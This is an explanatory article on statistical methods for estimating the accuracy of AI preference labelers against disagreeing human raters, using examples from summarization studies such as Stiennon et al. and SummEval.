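# Estimating the accuracy of AI preference labels when human raters disagree

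## Preference labels, reference labels and agreement

A preference label records which of two outputs a rater judged better. Developers of language models collect these labels in bulk because nobody knows how to write a formula for "helpful" or "a good summary", but most people can compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers use the labels to train new models and to compare finished ones. People used to supply nearly all of the labels, but AI systems now supply many of them. Developers usually check the AI labels by counting how often they match labels from people.

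Human labels are an imperfect check on AI labels because people disagree about which output is better. When comparing summaries, two people pick the same one only about three times in four. So when an AI system and a person choose differently, the person may be wrong. An AI system that matches human labels 75% of the time could therefore be right more or less often than that. The statistical problem is to find out which, using human labels that contain mistakes.

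### How people make preference labels

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes one such procedure. A team at OpenAI hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. Each rater (a person who gives preference labels or scores) first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. The rater then compared two summaries of the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The team gave raters a list of qualities in rough order of weight, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post, and told them there were no hard rules for trading one quality off against another. Two conscientious raters can therefore disagree about a pair in which one summary is clearer and the other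 more complete.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes other scales, some with a tie in the middle and some without. For training, developers commonly reduce the rating to a two-way choice, X or Y. Lambert also notes that the chosen output is often not correct in any absolute sense. A preference label is correct if it picks the better output, even when both outputs are wrong.

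The labels usually go into a reward model, a second neural network that reads a text and a candidate output and returns a single number as its score. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice. If the two summaries score r_X and r_Y, the predicted probability that the rater prefers X is

P(X preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_X − r_Y)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model then replaces the raters. It scores new summaries from the summarizing model, and further training pushes the summarizing model toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that some newer methods, including Direct Preference Optimization,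 skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. With either approach, a mistaken label pushes the model toward the worse output, and nothing in the procedure identifies the mistake.

### How an AI labeler replaces the rater

An AI labeler, which many papers call an "LLM judge", is a model that gives preference labels or scores in place of a human rater. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used one to label pairs of summaries. They gave a general-purpose language model instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and ended the prompt with "Preferred Response=". They then took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to one. A label might therefore be 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second.

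The order in which a model sees two candidates can affect which one it favours, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. They also tried asking the model to reason about the two summaries before choosing. They then trained a reward model in the usual way, but on AI labels instead of human ones. They estimate that AI labeling costs less than a tenth as much as human labeling. This helps explain why, according to Lambert, many teams new to this kind of training skip human data altogether. Developers have not made public how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

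### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers check an AI labeler by comparing its labels with human labels, called reference labels. A reference label may come from one rater or from a panel, a group of raters whose labels researchers pool, often by majority vote. The agreement rate between two parties is the share of comparisons on which they choose the same output. If an AI labeler and a rater choose the same output in 760 of 1,000 comparisons, their agreement rate is 76%.

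A party's accuracy is the share of comparisons on which its label matches the true label, meaning the label that is correct under a stated definition. That definition could be the majority verdict of all qualified readers or the verdict of an expert with unlimited time, and people can reasonably disagree about which to adopt. Under either definition, nobody observes the true label directly, so accuracy has to be inferred, unlike an agreement rate, which can be counted from two sets of labels.

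Published work blurs "accuracy" and "agreement", and the accuracies in the three papers described here are all agreement rates. Stiennon and colleagues measure "labeler accuracy" by how often raters chose the summary that the researchers preferred. The researchers had defined a good summary as one that is good by their own judgment, which makes this measure more defensible, but they did not always agree among themselves. Lee and colleagues score an AI label 1 if it matches the human preference and 0 if not, and call the average an accuracy. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports an "accuracy" of 92.67% for its AI labeler, measured against human labels on 300 answers.

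Medical statisticians encountered the same problem earlier with diagnostic tests. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that agreement "is not a measure of 'correctness'". Two tests can agree and both be wrong. Poor agreement between a new test and an old one can result from errors in either test, and the FDA adds that no statistical method can determine which is at fault from the comparison alone. It asks manufacturers to report such results as "percent agreement" and to use accuracy terms only for comparisons with an accepted standard.

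An agreement figure also depends on whose labels went into it, so a claim that an AI labeler agrees with humans is incomplete unless it identifies the humans. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, took 1,600 summaries that had been rated by a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers, and compared both sets of ratings with the scores of a single AI labeler. The labeler's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers' (a correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated). Carelessness among the crowdworkers is an unlikely explanation, because their pooled ratings were reliable, meaning that the panel would largely reproduce them. The two groups apparently valued different things in the summaries.

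Even true accuracy can mislead when it is reported as a single number. A confusion matrix, which shows how often a labeler gives each label for each true label, can reveal a labeler that does well on only one of the true labels. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge whether other models' exam answers were right, on questions with known solutions. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of one exam correctly, so a labeler that approved every answer would have been about 81% accurate without telling right from wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, which examined the answers, reached 84%. This is less of a problem for preference labels, because researchers can shuffle the order of the outputs so that neither position wins much more than half the time. But a labeler that favors the first position will still have a lopsided matrix.

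### Correcting for lucky matches

Someone who chooses between two outputs by tossing a coin will, on average, agree with any other labeler on half of the comparisons, regardless of how the other labeler chooses. The chance level for a two-way choice is therefore 50%, so an agreement rate of 75% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. Write A for the observed agreement rate and C for the agreement that two parties would reach by luck, if each kept its overall habits but paid no attention to the outputs. Then

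κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Suppose two raters judge 200 pairs and agree on 150, so A is 0.75. If each picks the left-hand output half the time, they would by chance both pick left on a quarter of the pairs and both pick right on another quarter. C is therefore 0.5, and kappa is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each instead picks the left-hand output 80% of the time, C rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 150 agreements give a kappa of 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22.

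If at least one party favours neither position, C is 0.5 and kappa is 2A − 1. In other settings, the raw and corrected figures can differ widely. For human judgments of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench test set, *Rating Roulette* (2025) gives a raw agreement of 0.827, which it calls "accuracy", and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478. Krippendorff's alpha is a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters.

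Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it does not measure whether the raters are correct. If the longer summary is on the left in about half the pairs, two raters who always prefer the longer one will have a kappa of 1, and both will be wrong whenever the shorter one is better. The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement, including kappa, by itself, because the overall figure can be good even when a new test matches very few of the old test's positive results or very few of its negative ones.

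### Mistakes that go together

Two friends watch a tennis match and call each ball in or out. Their calls mostly match because both are watching the same ball. Suppose a camera shows that one ball was in, but the first friend called it out. If the friends are sitting side by side behind the same pillar, this mistake makes it more likely that the second friend also called the ball out, but not if they are sitting at opposite ends of the court and each occasionally misses a ball by blinking.

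Two labelers, whether human raters or AI, satisfy conditional independence if, once the true label is known, learning that one erred does not change the odds that the other did. Shared errors, which are mistakes that several labelers tend to make on the same comparisons, violate this condition. In summarization, for example, a fluent sentence that gets a fact wrong might mislead both a hurried rater and an AI labeler.

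Agreement between two parties is stronger evidence that their labels are correct when their errors are independent. If each errs independently on 20% of comparisons, both are wrong on only 4%, so most of their matches are correct. If they err on exactly the same comparisons, both are wrong on 20%, and they always agree.

### Ten comparisons with a known answer

In the invented example below, two raters and an AI labeler each judge ten pairs of outputs, X and Y. The example includes the true labels, which are never known in practice. Bold letters are mistakes.

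| Comparison | True label | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | AI labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 3 | X | **Y** | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | **X** |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 6 | X | **Y** | **Y** | X |
| 7 | X | X | X | X |
| 8 | Y | **X** | Y | Y |
| 9 | Y | Y | **X** | Y |
| 10 | X | X | X | X |
| Correct | | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The AI labeler is right on nine comparisons, more than either rater. But it matches Rater 1 on six comparisons and Rater 2 on seven, while the raters match each other on seven. A researcher without the "True label" column would probably conclude that the AI labeler is about as good as a person, or slightly worse. Kappa would not correct this conclusion, since it is 0.4 both between the raters and between the AI labeler and Rater 2, and 0.23 between the AI labeler and Rater 1.

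Researchers often compare an AI labeler's agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports that its AI labeler agrees with human annotators on 86.7% of comparisons and that the annotators agree with each other on 88.9%. The paper concludes that the labeler is about as consistent with people as they are with one another. That is a fair conclusion about consistency, but a labeler either more or less accurate than the annotators could produce the same two figures.

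In five of the seven mismatches between the AI labeler and a rater, the rater is wrong. Real raters sometimes admit such mistakes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), researchers showed raters the verdict of GPT-4, then a leading model, whenever it differed from their own. The raters found GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. This at most suggests that the raters had been wrong, since seeing a confident verdict can also lead a rater to abandon a correct choice.

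Sending only the mismatches to a referee misses the cases where both raters make the same mistake. Suppose a perfect referee reviews the three comparisons on which the two raters differ (3, 8 and 9). The referee finds two mistakes by Rater 1 and one by Rater 2, but does not review comparison 6, where both are wrong, so one mistake by each rater goes uncounted. The FDA's guidance therefore calls for checking some of the agreed cases too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a comparison of two AI labelers, follows a similar design. Without seeing the benchmark's labels, people re-judged the items in a 990-item subset that at least one labeler had got wrong according to those labels, and also a sample that both had got right.

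If the "True label" column in the example were changed to match Rater 2's labels on all ten items, the AI labeler's accuracy would fall from nine in ten to seven in ten. Every agreement rate would stay the same, because none of the labels given by the two raters or the AI labeler would have changed. The same agreement rates are even possible if the AI labeler is wrong on all ten items. Rater 1 would then have been right on only four and Rater 2 on only three, so anyone who knew the raters to be competent could rule out this case.

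Estimating an AI labeler's accuracy from agreement rates requires at least some idea of how accurate the human raters are and whether the AI's mistakes are correlated with theirs. If the mistakes are not correlated, a short formula links agreement to accuracy. Often even the agreement rate among the human raters is missing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training with human feedback, most of which do not state this rate in their methods sections.

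## Deciding what counts as the correct label

Suppose someone asks Reddit whether to withhold rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. One summary of the post gives only the question, and a longer one adds that the landlord has booked a repair for Friday. Of 100 forum users, 60 prefer the short summary and 40 prefer the long one. How many of them are wrong depends on what "better" means, and developers can choose from at least four reasonable definitions.

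### Four definitions of the true label

The true label can be a fact that people perceive with error, such as whether a tennis ball was in or out. A developer could define the better summary as the one whose readers can answer more questions about the post. By that definition the long summary is better, and the 60 of 100 forum users who preferred the short one are wrong. Researchers can check this kind of label by quizzing people who have read each summary, without asking for anyone's opinion. But readers of longer summaries will usually score higher, so the developer may train a model to write summaries that few people want to read.

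Alternatively, the true label can be the majority view of a stated population. If the population is the forum's users, the short summary is correct. The 40 users who prefer the long summary then count as wrong, although each may have read carefully and reported an honest preference. A panel drawn from the population can also miss its majority view. If a researcher picks five forum users at random, there is a 32% chance that at least three prefer the long summary. Researchers have to state the population because the majority view can differ between populations, as Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers suggests.

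A developer who distrusts majorities can use the judgment of careful experts. Experts with plenty of time might choose the long summary, because a booked repair changes the advice that the tenant needs. Under this definition, a minority of ordinary readers can be right. The OpenAI team did something similar when it compared its raters with its own researchers. But experts disagree too, and their knowledge can lead them to choose the wrong label. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe experiments in which people read medical sentences and chose the relation each one expressed between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". The experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. When they already knew that a relation was true, they were also far more likely than crowdworkers to report it for a sentence that did not express it.

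Finally, there may be no single true label, only a distribution of views, such as 60% for the short summary and 40% for the long one. Neither choice is then right or wrong, so a labeler's accuracy on this pair is undefined. Researchers can still measure how close the labeler's probabilities come to the distribution. An AI labeler that gives the short summary a probability of 0.6 matches it exactly, while one that gives 0.95 is far off, even though both favor the same summary. Aroyo and Welty recommend this approach, which they call "crowd truth", for questions about the meaning of language. It needs many labels per item. In their experiments, the distribution of answers stabilized only with about 15 workers per sentence.

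An AI labeler that picks the long summary is therefore right if the correct label comes from the quiz or the experts, wrong if it comes from the forum's majority, and neither if the target is a distribution. Which definition to use depends on what the labels are for. Someone building a tool for the forum's users has good reason to use their majority, while someone whose summaries will go to housing advisers might prefer the experts' choice. It is best to decide before scoring the AI labeler, since one of the four definitions will probably make it look better than the others do.

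### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree about the boiler post for different reasons. One skims past the repair date and would choose differently on a second look. Two others read carefully but disagree about whether a summary should work like a headline or replace the post. A fourth finds both summaries acceptable and picks one because the form has no option for a tie.

Only the rater who skimmed has clearly made a mistake. A second look might correct it, but it wouldn't help the two who understand the task differently. They need clearer instructions, and the fourth rater needs a tie option. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts the causes into those in the data, the task and the rater, and separates systematic from random variation. This second distinction matters a great deal for estimating accuracy, because random slips tend to cancel out when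 researchers pool many labels, but if most of a panel misreads the instructions in the same way, pooling only makes the resulting labels look more certain.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of preference labels for chatbot answers. MultiPref has four raters per pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

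| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
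| Refusals: both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Raters in both datasets disagree most often because of length and level of detail, as in the boiler example. The last row covers chatbot mistakes, such as invented facts, which some raters miss and others notice but consider minor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater mistakes.

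The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. If one answer is much longer than the other, length may well be why the raters disagreed, but the data would look the same if a rater had clicked the wrong button. Classifying the disagreements by cause also took judgment. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so they often disagreed about why the raters had disagreed.

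### When both answers are acceptable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who find two answers acceptable but can select only one. It uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the instructions allow more than one correct rating. A form that accepts only one answer is a forced choice, while one that asks for a response set lets the rater select every option they consider acceptable.

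The two methods can give different winners. Suppose that 20 of the 100 forum users accept only the short summary, 30 accept only the long one, and 50 accept both. Suppose also that, when forced to choose, four in five of those who accept both take the short one because it is quicker to read.

| Response set | Users | Choose short | Choose long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Long only | 30 | 0 | 30 |
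| Both | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

When users must choose one summary, they prefer the short one 60 to 40. But 80 users accept the long summary, and only 70 accept the short one.

Suppose one AI labeler picks the short summary on pairs like this and another picks the long one. The first agrees with 60% of the users' forced choices and the second with 40%, so the usual validation scores the first higher. But the second is better if the goal is to pick summaries that people find acceptable.

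Guerdan and colleagues write the general relationship as a product:

O = F × E × θ*

Here θ* lists the share of raters who hold each stable response set, which is the set of options they would consistently endorse if they were careful. The error matrix, E, gives the probability that a rater with one stable set reports another by mistake. The forced-choice matrix, F, gives the probability that a rater picks each option from the set they report. Multiplying the three gives O, the share of raters observed choosing each option.

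Nobody in the table slips, so E has no effect. If one in ten of the users who accept a single summary slipped and endorsed the other one, O would move only from 60–40 to 61–39. The forced choice has a much larger effect. If the users who accept both summaries had split evenly between them, the long summary would have won by 55 to 45.

Researchers usually have only O, and they cannot work backward from it to θ*. A 60–40 split would also result if 60 users accepted only the short summary and 40 accepted only the long one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when nobody slips, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, so that each rater's response set contains exactly one option. For comparisons, they recommend adding a clearly defined tie option. Their model also assumes that, on a given item, all raters with the same response set have the same chance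 of slipping and the same way of choosing between acceptable options. They acknowledge that real raters may not behave like this.

To see how much the problem matters in practice, the researchers tested nine commercial models as AI labelers on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. The models gave both forced choices and response sets. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often a rater who ticked, say, "inconsistent" would also have accepted "consistent". Under each assumption, they chose the labeler that scored best on a given measure of agreement with people. They then checked how well that labeler performed a practical task, such as making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block.

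Labelers selected by the standard approach performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. One reason is that models differ in how they handle indeterminacy. When they rated the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a model that chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Collecting both kinds of rating on only 100 items corrected for this almost as well as having response sets for every item.

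The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on assumptions about people's response sets that the researchers could not check. Real response sets are available for a different task, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose several labels but chose just one in 83% of their responses. Most raters had a clear view, and much of the disagreement was between raters whose clear views differed, so a tie option would not have removed it. Ties may well be more common when people compare two decent summaries of the same post, since neither summary has to be wrong.

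### Disagreement as signal and as error

Many researchers argue that disagreement is information and that developers should stop trying to remove it. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention, and uses "human label variation" for differences among plausible answers. A single correct label makes sense for a question on which people largely agree, such as "Does this image contain a bird?", but often not for one like "Is this comment toxic?" Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed work from 2020 to 2025, go further and call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as technical noise.

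Aroyo and Welty give an example of what developers lose by ignoring disagreement. Every worker chose the relation "treats" for a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about another sentence, which said that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War. They were right to disagree, because that sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus without quite stating it. More detailed guidelines made workers agree more often but did not improve the labels, because workers had to give answers they did not necessarily believe.

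Not every disagreement is informative. Aroyo and Welty accept that disagreement can also reflect poor work, and they flag workers who consistently disagree with everyone else. Plank likewise describes separating errors from signal as an important and largely overlooked problem.

The clearest sign of error is a rater who disagrees with their own earlier label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, random choices would match about 50% of the time.

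Suppose each person has a favorite in every pair and picks it with the same probability each time. A self-agreement rate of 68% implies that this probability is 80%, because the person would then pick the favorite twice in 64% of cases and the other answer twice in 4%. Even an AI labeler that always picked each person's favorite would match only 80% of their labels. With so few comparisons, the true rate of self-agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower.

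Consistency was especially low when people had called an answer only "slightly better", and the researchers left those comparisons out when they tested models. Zhang and colleagues also left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, so their finding that few disagreements are mistakes may not hold for preference data as a whole.

People also recognize many of their own mistakes when they review their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labeled 500 items in the sentence task described above and explained each label. They later reviewed their own explanations and each other's. On 37.6% of the items, at least one person decided their own label was a mistake. After the review, far more items had a single label.

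*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels do not express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer differently the next time. Removing the least consistent raters from a dataset reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This does not prove that the removed raters were wrong, because removing them also changed whose views the panel represented. Ghafouri and colleagues expect labels that express no preference to be less of a problem when one answer is clearly better than the other.

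However, a rater can be inconsistent without making a mistake. Someone who finds both summaries acceptable might choose the short one on Monday and the long one on Thursday, and neither label would be an error in any useful sense. Consistent labels can also be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can repeat every label while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

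People can disagree with each other and still be consistent in their own judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again in reverse order, their ratings changed by a third of a point or less on average. Yet the correlation between different people's ratings of overall similarity was only 0.47. Carelessness cannot explain much of that disagreement, since careless raters would also have contradicted themselves.

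### Testing whether a latent-truth model suits the task

A latent-truth model treats the true label as unobserved and estimates it together with each rater's error rates. It produces these estimates even if there is no single true label, in which case it counts a minority's sincere opinions as mistakes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, disagreement is mainly random error when raters share an understanding of what they are rating, have stable views, and use a rating form that does not distort those views. A developer can check these conditions on a pilot sample of perhaps 100 comparisons before fitting a model.

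1. Write down the definition of the true label in a sentence, and apply it to some pairs on which raters disagree. At least one of the raters should be wrong in each case. If two careful people could both be right, the definition needs more work or the task has no single true label.

2. Let raters mark both outputs as acceptable. If they often do, a model with only two possible true labels is a poor fit, and the developer should add a tie option or collect response sets.

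3. Show raters some of the same pairs again several days later, with the order reversed, and compare how often they match themselves with how often they match each other. If there is one true label per pair and raters only slip at random, the two rates should be close. Differences in skill open only a small gap. Two raters with accuracies of 70% and 90% would match themselves 70% of the time on average, and each other 66% of the time. If raters match themselves 95% of the time but each other only 75%, they probably hold different views or understand the task differently.

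4. Ask raters who disagree to explain their labels and review each other's explanations. If most of the disagreements end with someone withdrawing a label, they were probably mistakes. If people understand the other side and still stand by their choice, the developer can clarify the instructions or analyze groups with different views separately.

A task may pass for some comparisons and fail for others. For example, raters might be consistent when one summary is much better but close to random when the difference is slight. The developer could then fit the model to the clear cases alone, but the resulting accuracy estimate would apply only to those cases, which are probably also the easiest for an AI labeler.

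## How often human raters agree about summaries

When two people compare summaries of the same Reddit post, they pick the same one in roughly 60% to 85% of cases. The rate depends on the summaries, the raters, and how researchers count agreement. Stiennon and colleagues published enough detail about their OpenAI project to show how much each factor matters.

### How OpenAI chose and trained its raters

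The OpenAI researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They also hired a few raters, discussed disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the weakest performers.

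Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a pool that other raters also judged. This let the team calculate agreement rates and show raters the cases where they had disagreed. Most of the remaining comparisons went to only one rater.

These agreement rates therefore come from raters who had learned the researchers' preferences and were kept on partly because they shared them. Other readers would probably agree with the researchers less often. Stiennon and colleagues cite, as a warning, an earlier project in which raters preferred summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor.

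The team counted two people as agreeing whenever they preferred the same summary, however confident they were, and left out pairs of summaries on which either was indifferent. Leaving out these ties probably raises the agreement rate. Suppose two people agree on 73% of the pairs on which both have a preference, but at least one of them is indifferent on a fifth of all pairs. If they had to choose on the tied pairs too, and matched on half of them by chance, their overall agreement rate would be about 68%.

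### Agreement rates for Reddit summaries

| Comparisons | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs written by one small model | A rater and a researcher | 77% ± 2 |
| Pairs written by one small model | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
| Training data | A rater and a researcher | 73% ± 3 |
| Training data | Two raters | 72% |
| Final evaluation | A rater and a researcher | 73% ± 3 |
| Final evaluation | Two raters | 73% ± 2 |

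The margins are standard errors, so the true rate is probably within about two margins of the reported rate. For agreement between two researchers, that range is 65% to 81%. The raters may therefore not really have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

On the pairs from the small model, two raters agreed with each other only 69% of the time, less often than they agreed with the researchers. The gap would make sense if the researchers made fewer mistakes, but then the researchers should have agreed with each other most often, and they apparently did not. Perhaps the three figures come from partly different comparisons.

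Pooling labels from several raters increased agreement with the researchers. On training comparisons with enough labels, a single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three raters did so 77% of the time. On the pairs from the small model, pooling at least three raters gave 84% agreement. Some of the raters' disagreements with the researchers were therefore probably random mistakes, which pooling tends to cancel out.

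### What raises or lowers the rate

Agreement was lowest, at about 65%, when the least proficient raters compared two summaries from a model trained on human feedback. It was highest, at about 85%, when the most proficient raters compared a model's summary with one written by a person. This range reflects both the raters' skill and the difficulty of the pairs. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, so difficulty alone can probably change the rate by about 15 points.

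Stiennon and colleagues also report agreement on pairs in which one model wrote both summaries, so that neither came from a better writer.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Two raters | A rater and a panel of other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, Reddit posts | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 |
| Larger model, Reddit posts | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 |
| Larger model trained on human feedback, Reddit posts | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 |
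| Larger model, news articles | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 |

The drop to 60% for the model trained on human feedback could be chance, given the wide margin of error, but it fits the researchers' experience that such pairs are the hardest. If better models write summaries that are harder to tell apart, an agreement rate measured on an old model's summaries will overstate agreement on a new model's.

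Some pairs are hard to judge because each summary has a different fault. In one post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both worries but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. Two of these seven raters, picked at random, would agree only 43% of the time, compared with 50% if each rater chose a summary at random. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the problem, so it is not typical.

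Filtering by confidence also changes the agreement rate. For each rater, the team found the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' labels 80% of the time, and it used only those labels when choosing between reward models. Agreement on the filtered labels would therefore be about 80% by design. Reward models did better when the team included the less confident labels in training, and leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement did not help.

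Discussion had the largest effect. Researchers who had talked through the cases agreed on about 95% of them. Discussion can reveal a detail that someone missed, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague. In both cases, their labels are no longer independent, so the 95% rate is a poor estimate of how often two people would agree if they worked alone.

The human agreement rate for a dataset depends on which pairs and raters are included, whether ties are left out, and whether agreement was measured after a discussion. The OpenAI data could support a figure of 60%, 73% or 95%, so anyone who quotes one of these should state those conditions.

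### Experts and crowdworkers in SummEval

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected the expert and crowdworker scores that Narayanan later compared with an AI labeler's. The 1,600 summaries came from 16 systems, each of which had summarized the same 100 news articles. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- **Coherence:** the sentences fit together.
- **Consistency:** the facts match the article.
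- **Fluency:** each sentence is well written.
- **Relevance:** the summary includes what matters and leaves out the rest.

Three experts scored every summary. Two had written academic papers on summarization, and the third a thesis on it. Five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, also scored each summary. To qualify, they needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%.

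Agreement rates are awkward for five-point scores, because a 4 and a 5 are nearly a match while a 1 and a 5 are not. Fabbri and colleagues therefore used a version of Krippendorff's alpha that takes the size of the gap into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average squared gap between two raters' scores for the same summary, and D_e is the average squared gap between two scores drawn at random from the whole dataset. If D_o is 1 and D_e is 2, alpha is 0.5.

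The crowdworkers at first agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41. The experts then did a second round, in which they rechecked scores that differed by more than two points. If two of the three experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked the score. Otherwise, all three did. They could see each other's scores while rechecking, and their alpha rose to 0.71.

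Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure could pull scores toward the first-round average, although they encouraged the experts to stay critical. Only the experts had a second round, so their 0.71 does not show that they were better than the crowdworkers at independently reaching the same score.

*Rating Roulette* and Narayanan break alpha down by criterion, using the experts' final scores and a version of alpha for ranked categories.

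| Criterion | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Relevance | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The experts agreed much more about whether a summary was factually right than about whether it covered what mattered, while the crowdworkers agreed about equally on all four criteria. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers did not separate the criteria and let their overall impression influence every score.

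One summary in the dataset describes a guard slipping outside Buckingham Palace and says the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". Its facts are correct. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowdworkers apparently noticed a problem but wrongly lowered the consistency score for it as well as the fluency score.

Fabbri and colleagues averaged the experts' scores and the crowdworkers' scores separately for each summary, and found that the correlation between the two averages was close to zero.

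### When a reliable panel measures something else

An AI labeler that matches one of these panels will not match the other. In Narayanan's comparison, the labeler tracked the experts' scores fairly well but barely tracked the crowdworkers' scores.

Random scoring by the crowdworkers cannot explain this, because their pooled scores were reliable. If R₁ is the correlation between two raters from the same panel, the reliability of the average of k such raters is

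R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

For coherence, R₁ is 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.56 among the experts. Averaging five crowdworkers gives a reliability of 0.83, and averaging three experts gives 0.79. The crowd panel is slightly more reliable because it is larger.

A labeler's expected correlation with a panel's average rating can't exceed the square root of that average's reliability. For the crowd panel on coherence, this ceiling is 0.91. The usual correction for noisy raters divides the observed correlation by the ceiling, which here raises the AI labeler's correlation with the crowdworkers only from 0.030 to 0.033. Noise in the crowdworkers' ratings therefore doesn't explain the low correlation.

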